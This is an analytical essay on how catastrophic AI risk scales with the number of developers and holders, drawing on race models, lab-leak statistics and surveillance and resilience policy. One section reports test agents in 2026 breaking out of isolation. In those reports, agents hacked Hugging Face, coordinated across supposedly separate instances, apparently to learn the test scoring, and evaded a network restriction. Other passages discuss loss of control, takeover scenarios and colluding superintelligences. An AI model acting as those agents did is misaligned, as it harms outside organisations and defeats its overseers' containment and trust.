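Suppose ten companies develop very powerful AI and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a catastrophic accident. The chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is 9.6 percent. Over ten years it is 63 percent.

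Deployers, the companies and people who put AI systems to work, add to the total risk. They far outnumber developers, but each can usually do much less damage. If 100,000 deployers each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, they would add as much risk as the ten developers. Most deployers probably have no chance of causing one, since a badly configured agent in an accounting office, for example, can do only limited damage.

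### When only one accident counts

Multiplying the developers' chances of avoiding an accident is right if each runs its own risk whatever happens to the others, but not if the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome for everyone. That could happen because its owner can stop all the other projects, or because it escapes control and ends the race. If each finished system has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance of catastrophe is 9.6 percent when ten systems are finished, but only 1 percent when the race ends with the first, however many developers take part.

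That 1 percent figure is based on the assumption that the developers are equally careful. Suppose instead that nine have a 1 percent chance of disaster and the tenth, which skips most of its tests, has a 20 percent chance.

| Which systems count | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten | 27% |
| Only the first, and each developer is equally likely to finish first | 2.9% |
| Only the first, and the careless developer finishes first | 20% |

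Skipping tests saves time, so a careless developer is more likely than the others to finish first. In a race with a single winner, the number of developers therefore matters mainly because it affects how careful the winner is.

No developer's lead has been decisive so far. Open-weight models have followed the best closed ones within months, and the leading companies regularly overtake each other. The single-winner picture requires a system so powerful that a lead of a few months is decisive. If the two pictures are equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe with ten equally careful developers is halfway between 1 and 9.6 percent, or 5.3 percent. In both pictures, accidents with weaker systems built before such a system add up across developers.

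### How a race makes each developer less careful

The calculation with ten developers kept p at 1 percent, but p may rise with N, because competitors who fear losing have a reason to cut corners. This situation is an example of Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect this probability.

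Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, however many rivals it has. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it wins, but among n equal teams it wins only one time in n. So the more teams there are, the less each one loses by cutting safety. The teams settle at the level where none would gain by changing its own choice:

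s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, which means the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams counts for twice as much as the gap between full precautions and none.

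| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

These are the chances that the winner causes a disaster, so multiplying them by the number of teams would overstate the risk. The extra risk comes entirely from the winner having taken fewer precautions.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Disaster is much less likely when the teams are less hostile to each other. For example, with five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

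More teams do not always mean more risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, only weak teams skimp on precautions. A weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. It rises to 3.8 percent with ten, because more teams then think it worth taking the risk.

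The percentages mean little because the model assumes that teams can't agree on common rules, that no government supervises them, and that they all judge the danger correctly. It also assumes that a disaster is worse for a team than a rival's victory by at most the value of winning, which seems badly wrong if the disaster might kill everybody.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that last restriction and lets the harm from losing control be many times the value of winning. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If the states put a low value on avoiding catastrophe, both race, as in the older model. If they put a high enough value on it, each does best to pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes,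 both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the state behind races to overtake it.

This answers the claim that self-interest always makes states race. But governments in the model act on the danger they perceive, so a government that wrongly believes its own project is safe will still race. Roussel and colleagues include only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. With ten states or companies in the race, a pause could fail because just one of them thought the risk worth taking.

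### One mistaken judgment among many

A single actor can also cause the damage when nobody is racing and everybody means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten developers each hold a model with dangerous skills, and that publishing its weights would do more harm than good. Each developer weighs the question honestly but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. That one mistake would raise N, the number of actors who hold powerful AI, for the whole world.

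In the paper's model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The agents are unbiased, so the average estimate tends to be about right. But the action goes ahead if any agent's estimate is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of agents. If the true value is −1 and a typical error is 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of four agents does is about 50 percent.

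In the late 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although the four governments thought to know the secret had all kept it. Its staff argued that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War. Thomas Austin made a clearer mistake when he released wild rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier, but he was the one who thought it would do little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

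Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning agents in such a situation should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, although that may be impossible when the evidence is itself dangerous. They can also require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. A third option is to vote. If ten developers, each with a 10 percent chance of error, agreed to publish only when at least six favoured it, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65 percent to about one in 7,000.

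That figure depends on the developers making independent mistakes. Developers who read the same research and hire from the same universities may share an error that a vote wouldn't correct, but the 65 percent would then be too high.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that many changes people now regard as progress began with somebody who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, and a vote among the officials with access to them would probably have gone against him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, stresses this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did some good.

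The objection is weaker for the release of dangerous AI models, because most famous mavericks could have done only limited harm if they were wrong. A published model can't be recalled, and the harm in the worst case might be far greater than the benefit in the best case. But the curse applies only if a release is harmful on balance, which probably wasn't true of most open-weight models so far. A rule that let a majority of competitors block a release could also easily suppress useful work.

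### Escapes from laboratories

Nobody has measured how often AI developers have serious accidents. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are the closest comparison with a measured accident rate, and researchers have used that rate to do the same multiplication.

Laboratory accidents do happen. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mentions a smallpox outbreak linked to a Birmingham laboratory in the late 1970s and SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. None of these outbreaks became a pandemic.

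The dispute over rates began with experiments that made bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used American records from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. The records showed four staff infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that such an infection would spread globally, and so a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did this work.

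The death toll would depend on the strain. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) gives a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Only the top of that range passes Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion. The 1.6 billion figure is for a flu that infects more than a third of the world's population and kills 60 percent of those infected.

Klotz (2019), in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, also accounted for the number of laboratories. He found at least 14 institutions that had created or worked on the most worrying kinds of flu virus. He considered infections that nobody detected or reported in time, because an infected worker who doesn't know it can carry the virus home. The next table gives his estimate of the chance of at least one such release from the 14 institutions.

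| Source of the accident rate | Rate per institution per year | Chance of a release in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Federal records of work with dangerous agents, cut tenfold for extra precautions | 0.025% | 1.7% |
| The same federal records | 0.25% | 16% |
| Incident reports to the National Institutes of Health | 1.6% to 2.8% | 68% to 87% |

The two sets of records differ by a factor of about five to ten, and Klotz could not fully explain why. One cause may be that some institutions filed their first report only after a serious accident, which makes accidents look more frequent. He used the lower federal figure and assumed a 15 percent chance that a release starts a pandemic. Together these imply a 2.5 percent chance of a pandemic within five years, or about one pandemic every 190 years.

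The virologist Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the disputed experiments in Rotterdam, had already criticized this approach in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that average accident rates are a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory built for the purpose. None of the infections in the American records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used involved a virus, so he took one infection per 70,000 worker-years as his upper limit. He then divided by ten for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs; by about three for vaccination; by five for antiviral drugs; by a hundred because treated workers would shed less virus; by another hundred for quarantine; and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He estimated that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

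Those six factors reduce the risk almost three-million-fold, but Fouchier conceded that nobody had measured the effect of the individual safety measures. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten arbitrary and thought treatment would cut infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not a hundred. They added that zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to 3/2,044, or 0.15 percent a year. The same rule limits what a clean record can prove about attackers.

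Their most important objection was that one mistake can bypass all the safeguards at once. In three incidents at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly believing it was harmless. Vaccinating that laboratory's staff doesn't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. If there is just a 1 percent chance that an accident is of this kind, the expected wait falls from 33 billion years to about 1.2 million, even with Fouchier's starting rate for infections and the high end of the range for spread.

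The estimate of 33 billion years is not credible, but Fouchier had a better argument. Natural flu pandemics have arrived about every 30 years, roughly six times as often as laboratory pandemics would under Klotz's lower figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a detailed study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance that an accident in American work of this type causes a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. Multiplying by four to include other countries gives 0.008 to 0.4 percent, and Klotz's estimate is slightly above the top of that range. Informed estimates therefore differ by a factor of 50 or more, even in a field with registered laboratories, compulsory reporting and years of accident records.

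The number of laboratories has meanwhile grown. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, in 2010 and 2011. Cohen and colleagues count 51 in 2023, with 15 more planned. In their simulations, one worker infected with a virus like the original Covid strain started an outbreak of at least 50 cases 42 percent of the time. Testing staff weekly reduced that to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how sensitive the test was and how quickly people isolated. Weekly testing could therefore offset at most a rise of roughly 40 to 110 percent in the number of laboratories.

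### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

AI developers also had escapes in 2026, when agents they were testing acted on other people's computers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

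On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. It blamed tests that staff had configured wrongly. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run.

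Agents from Meta and Google also acted on outside systems during tests, and accounts of both cases name the same testing contractor. Mondaq links a single contractor to incidents at four AI companies. This affects what can be inferred about each developer from the incidents. Four independent accidents in one year would be surprising unless each developer had at least a 47 percent chance of one. If one contractor's mistake caused all four, a 5 percent yearly chance of such a mistake would fit. A problem at a shared contractor is also easier to fix, since correcting its procedures would help every customer at once.

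None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, and it is unclear how many such incidents to expect for each serious one. American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none of the infected people passed the disease on. AI has no comparable record, because developers have no common duty to report and nobody counts the tests that went well. The AI incidents show that skilled teams at well-funded companies can wrongly believe they have sealed off a test, which is the same kind of mistake the CDC's staff made.

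Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish two ways in which people could lose control of an AI system. The system may pursue goals its developers didn't intend, or it may malfunction. The Hugging Face case looks more like the first, and a wrongly configured test is closer to the second. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the problem of unintended goals. Once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a disaster, they think society is very likely to face the threat of one at some point.

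That conclusion and the claim that the chance of catastrophe "approaches one" both depend on the yearly risk not falling quickly enough. Stix and colleagues think people could keep that risk low indefinitely, and much of what they recommend applies to deployers. For example, a company can give an agent only the permissions its task needs and consider what else the agent could do with each tool. Such limits would contain the damage if a widely used model malfunctioned at many deployers at once.

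### Whether developers catch one another's errors

The strongest reason to think several developers could be safer than one is that they can find faults in each other's systems. Competitors may use different methods, publish different tests and have an interest in exposing a rival's mistakes. A lone developer has no outsider to notice a mistaken assumption. This is the danger in a Type-0 vulnerability, where everyone involved has judged a harmful technology to be safe.

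Suppose again that each of ten developers would have a 1 percent chance per year of a catastrophic accident if nobody checked its work, and that each of the other nine has an independent chance of spotting the problem in time.

| Chance that each rival spots a given problem | Yearly chance of catastrophe, ten developers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 23% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 0.1% |

In this example, a lone developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, so ten developers are safer than one only if each rival would catch more than about 23 percent of the others' fatal mistakes. That would be hard, since companies keep their most advanced systems secret until release, and harder still if the developers share blind spots. If a tenth of the mistakes were invisible to all ten, perhaps because they relied on the same tools or contractor, those mistakes alone would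 keep the risk at about 1 percent, the same as for a lone developer.

Developers have to see each other's work to find faults in it, but in the race model, teams that know more about each other's capabilities take greater risks. Sharing only the faults would avoid this, but a description of an accident often reveals what the system can do. For example, OpenAI's rivals learned from the Hugging Face reports both that its isolation had failed and that its agents could carry out such an attack.

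Outsiders caught some of the errors described here, but only after something had gone wrong. Hugging Face found the break-in on its own systems before OpenAI had identified the cause. In 2014 a CDC laboratory sent a sample of mild bird flu to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory without realising that it also contained the deadly H5N1 strain. The poultry laboratory discovered the mistake after its chickens died and told the CDC laboratory in May, but the CDC's leadership didn't find out until about six weeks later. Companies that compete for customers have stronger reasons than a public agency to keep such news to themselves.

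## Fewer holders or a more resilient society

Rival developers catch too few of one another's mistakes to offset the risk from a growing number of holders, N. Governments and companies therefore have to keep N small, make each holder less likely to attack or blunder, or limit the damage when one does.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places such measures along the chain of events that leads to harm. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm grows. Measures at the first two stages lower N. The paper calls measures at the later stages "adaptation" and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers are avoidance, because they make the attempt less attractive. Tools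 that find and patch flaws in the grid's software are defence. Backup generators in hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid are remedies.

All three kinds of adaptation lower p, the yearly risk from each holder, because an attack whose damage stays below the threshold doesn't count as a catastrophe. Their effects multiply. If limits on access remove 70 percent of holders, policing stops 70 percent of the remaining attempts, and good preparation keeps 70 percent of the successes below the threshold, the hazard rate falls by about 97 percent. That holds only if the measures fail independently, and an attacker clever enough to get past the limits on access may also be hard for the police to catch.

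### Denying terrorists the capability

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's best-known proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that great powers deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They don't expect threats to restrain terrorists, so the paper also contains a plan for keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands.

Under one proposal, governments would treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient and any planned transfer, officers would inspect data centres in person, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from known landmarks, and lock itself if it had been smuggled abroad.

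For model weights, they propose security strong enough to stop terrorists and disaffected employees, but not the most capable states. They think keeping out a superpower could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about publication than espionage, because terrorists could use published weights indefinitely, and they suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

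They want companies that offer models as a service to use refusals, filters and identity checks. A virologist could get help with dangerous topics after proving who she was, while a new anonymous account could not. Developers would be presumed partly liable if somebody used their model to cause great harm, for example by making a weapon of mass destruction.

The three writers expect each of these layers to fail sometimes, so they rely on several. They accept that rival superpowers will have capable AI, and want to limit the number of holders to a handful of states and supervised companies.

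### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that terrorists will attempt attacks with AI, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she thinks Hendrycks and his co-writers have chosen the wrong goal. Governments can track the most advanced models because training one takes an enormous number of chips. Preventing misuse, however, means restricting every model that reaches a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice engineer smallpox, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

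Bernardi and colleagues give an example of how fast training costs can fall. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If that rate continued, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million after six years and $10,000 after ten. A licensing scheme that began with a few large companies would end up covering small businesses and then individuals.

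Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner would use the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, to prepare for that capability. In hacking, that could mean helping the operators of power and water systems rework their security before attackers have good tools. In biology, it could mean stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production. She supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer, and wants better forecasts so that preparation can start earlier. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun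 for AI's ability to help novices make known pathogens.

Toner admits that her strategy could fail. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only human misuse, and she has less hope that adaptation would protect people from machines smarter than they are. She thinks export controls on chips are much more realistic for the different goal of reducing the number of players that can train the most advanced models.

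The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want only a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, want it as a lasting policy. Toner shows that such a policy gets steadily harder to sustain, but not that a good defense will be ready when the delay ends.

### Who has to wait when a company withholds a model

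Delaying access to a powerful AI system is useful only if it delays the people who might cause a catastrophe. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a company deciding whether to publish such a system's weights. If the company withholds them, other people can still try to get something as good by building it, stealing it, training a copy on the original's answers, or downloading a foreign model.

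Commey gives each group a rate λ at which it finds an adequate substitute. After t years the chance that it has one is 1 − e^(−λt). Publication would raise that chance to one immediately, so the chance that a group still lacks the capability because of the company's decision is:

e^(−λt)

His illustrative rates imply an average wait of about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. After one year, a sophisticated attacker would have a 39 percent chance of still lacking the capability, and a defender would have a 50 percent chance. An amateur attacker with no other source would certainly still lack it.

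Withholding a model mostly delays people with few resources. These include the lone attackers who matter most to the argument about many holders, but also the volunteers who maintain widely used software. In hacking, where defenders need the same tools as attackers, the delay could do the volunteers a lot of harm. The harm to defenders is probably smaller in biology, because factories and clinical trials limit the defense more than access to a model does.

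The model assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. In practice, one foreign release can supply everybody, including amateurs, on the same day. Open-weight models already do this within months of the release of the best closed models.

A company can also give selected defenders the model early and publish it later. That gives them a head start only if they put it to use before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes. If defenders take effect at rate μ and attackers find a substitute at rate λ, the chance that a head start of τ years works is:

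μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table applies this formula to three cases, using average times. The left-hand column of results uses Commey's illustrative rates.

| Length of head start | Defenders need 5 months, attackers 1 year | Defenders need 2 years, attackers 1 year | Defenders need 2 years, attackers 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 10% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% | 10% |
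| 1 year | 70% | 26% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 34% | 11% |

If defenders are slow, a longer head start barely helps. Giving them the money, staff and practice to act in five months instead of two years helps far more, however long the head start is.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with default safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, giving defenders a head start before publishing in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. Permanent control came out best in 32 percent of combinations with wider ranges and 8 percent with narrower ones. Publishing with default safeguards did well because the safeguards may still deter casual misusers, even though an expert can remove them.

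Permanent control won most often when amateur misuse was severe, in 38 percent of cases in the worst quarter of the range, compared with 2.5 percent in the mildest quarter. The model's user has to enter the cost of a catastrophe. Somebody who thinks a published AI model could help a loner kill a billion people would enter a cost high enough to make control win in almost every case, so the model can't settle that dispute.

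### Bostrom's case for watching everybody

Bostrom doubts that limits on access can stabilize a vulnerable world for long. As in the easy-nukes story, secrets leak, the materials may already be widely available, and punishment doesn't deter people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He concludes that only two changes would protect civilization against most of the dangerous technologies it might invent. States would have to be able to stop almost any individual or small group from committing a highly illegal act, and the world would need a reliable way to settle the gravest disputes between states.

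Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to remote computers. AI systems interpret what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to an official, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other officials supervise those who monitor the wearers. He calculates that covering the whole world at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The system might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

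The more damage each attacker can do, the more reliable the system would have to be. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be about 8,000 people. Suppose each of them made one attempt with an easy nuclear bomb that would kill a million people. If police stopped 90 percent of the attempts, the other 800 would kill 800 million people, which is below the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. If each attacker instead had a pathogen that could cause a catastrophe by itself, police who stopped 99.9 percent of the attempts would still let eight through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of them, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

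Bostrom also wants strong global governance, partly because even one state that refused to watch its citizens could shelter attackers. He thinks it could come from international institutions or, in an emergency, from one superpower dominant enough to impose the system on everyone else.

Bostrom concedes that the costs could be severe. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. People who know they are being recorded may become bland and conformist. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, no rival society would remain to show a better way. He claims only that the possibility of inventing a technology that destroys civilisation by default is one more reason in favour of surveillance and world government, not that the protection is worth these costs.

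Bostrom argues that waiting for a particular danger to appear before building a surveillance system could leave too little time, because the warning might last only days and the system would take years to build. Governments could build one early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government might switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce that risk. He also argues that a carefully designed system begun in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but it assumes that the system's safeguards would survive the panic.

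Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous material, and suppliers could verify their customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. These measures would help most in the early years of a technology, when only a few trained people can use it. They intrude much less than the freedom tag, but they protect only against dangers somebody has thought of.

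### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that governments should make society harder to damage before they restrict what people may build. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making laws. An emergency order that stopped a company from publishing a model because a stranger might misuse it would have all three features.

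They note that the limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable, though at enormous cost, because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. They think AI has no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are public and rivals catch up within months. Governments also built the nuclear regime only once, whereas new digital technologies with dangerous uses will keep appearing, and each could bring new demands for control.

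Their historical example is encryption. The American government restricted its export, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to software that finds flaws automatically. Such tools have long been free to download and have long outperformed unaided people. Defenders gained from them because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. They expect AI-assisted hacking to put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real risk, and want public money for testing and repairing those institutions' systems.

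Their strongest point is that a country that relies on keeping models scarce has one line of defense, which a cheaper way to train models could suddenly remove. Better screening of DNA orders would still work after that. They accept some controls, and regard chip export limits and testing before release as modest measures that might give defenders time.

But the examples from computing are all harms that people recovered from. Defenders learned from each worm and each stolen password, and were better prepared for the next attack. Resilience offers much less protection when the first successful attack could be the catastrophe, because the learning has to happen beforehand, and governments are bad at that. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the number of people who have to cooperate. One official can order a company to stop, but preparing thousands of hospitals takes laws, budgets and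 years of administration. Bernardi and colleagues similarly note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood.

### Armour for the sheep

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for resilience even if a superintelligent AI turns against people. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems escape control and kill nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the story while everybody else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and germicidal lamps in buildings.

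Vitalik Buterin wants defenses that "armor the sheep", protecting potential targets instead of trying to find every attacker. He thinks that universal surveillance would need one dominant power, which the world doesn't have, and that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it for attack. Protection spread across millions of buildings and computers has no central control to capture. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* quotes him proposing that owners be liable if an AI takes over their equipment in the course of a catastrophic attack, which would give every owner a reason to pay for securing their machines.

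Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that armour is better where it exists, but sometimes it doesn't. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody could live in body armour. Kokotajlo also doubts that the defenses would be ready. If the few leading companies had merged, or their AI systems were all untrustworthy, the AI developing the defenses could itself be the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting superintelligence development, added that defenses rarely arrive first, and that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in protection against the next pandemic.

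The objection is stronger when there are many possible kinds of attack, because defenders have to stop every kind and an attacker needs only one to succeed. If ten cheap technologies could each cause a catastrophe, and the world had an independent 90 percent chance of finding an adequate defense against each, it would have only a 35 percent chance of finding all ten defenses. Bostrom allows for the worst case, in which destruction keeps its advantage over defense however far technology advances. In that case delay doesn't solve the problem, and preventing a catastrophe requires keeping N small or watching the holders.

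The choice between limiting who holds powerful AI and building resilience therefore depends on disputed facts about each threat. Defenders can permanently repair software flaws, so resilience deserves most of the effort there. For mirror bacteria, which immune systems might not recognise, restriction deserves most of the effort, because there is no known defence to distribute and nobody can make the bacteria yet.

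### The danger of too few holders

Any plan that keeps the number of holders small leaves a few people in control of the world's most powerful technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn of a "strategic monopoly", in which one state uses AI to overcome every rival, even those with nuclear weapons. They compare such a state to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs, and think AI-driven surveillance could make its rule impossible to overthrow. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that did this work and obeyed one person would remove that check.

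Commey models a similar danger as a one-time loss if somebody captures the company that controls the AI, either politically or by breaking in. When he raised that loss from the bottom quarter of its range to the top, the share of cases in which permanent control was the best policy fell from 26 to 13 percent.

The risk from misuse and accidents rises with N, while the risk that a holder seizes power probably falls, because other holders can resist. Let a be the chance per decade that one holder causes a catastrophe, and c the chance per decade that a sole holder would seize lasting control of the world. Suppose that with N holders the total chance of a seizure is c/N. Then:

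Total risk = aN + c/N

The table uses invented values, with a at 0.1 percent and c at 10 percent.

| Holders | Misuse or accident | Seizure of power | Total per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The total is lowest when N is the square root of c/a, which is ten here. Missing this number by a factor of two in either direction raises the total by only a quarter, but missing it by a factor of ten makes the total about five times as high.

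Better defenses improve the trade-off between the risk of a catastrophe caused by one holder and the risk of a seizure of power. If resilience cut a to a hundredth of its value, the best number of holders would rise from 10 to 100, and the total risk would fall from 2 to 0.2 percent. If the number stayed at 10, the total would fall only to about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the risk of a seizure of power. So people who fear concentrated power have as much reason to pay for vaccines and secure software as people who fear terrorists do.

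### What would settle the best number

Nobody has measured a or c, and people who disagree about either can reach very different answers. The best number of holders is 100 if a is 0.001 percent and about 3 if a is 1 percent. For somebody who thinks these two values are equally likely, the average risk is lowest with between 4 and 5 holders. That is close to the answer for the higher value because having too many holders when a is 1 percent adds far more risk than having too few when a is 0.001 percent.

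The shape of the second term is even less certain. The formula c/N assumes that each holder's chance of seizing power is inversely proportional to the square of N. If it were inversely proportional to N instead, the total chance of a seizure would stay at c, and adding holders would only increase the risk of misuse. Extra holders also help only if they would oppose a seizure. Three companies that merged, or ten that answered to the same government, would count as one holder. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden warned that several untrustworthy superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

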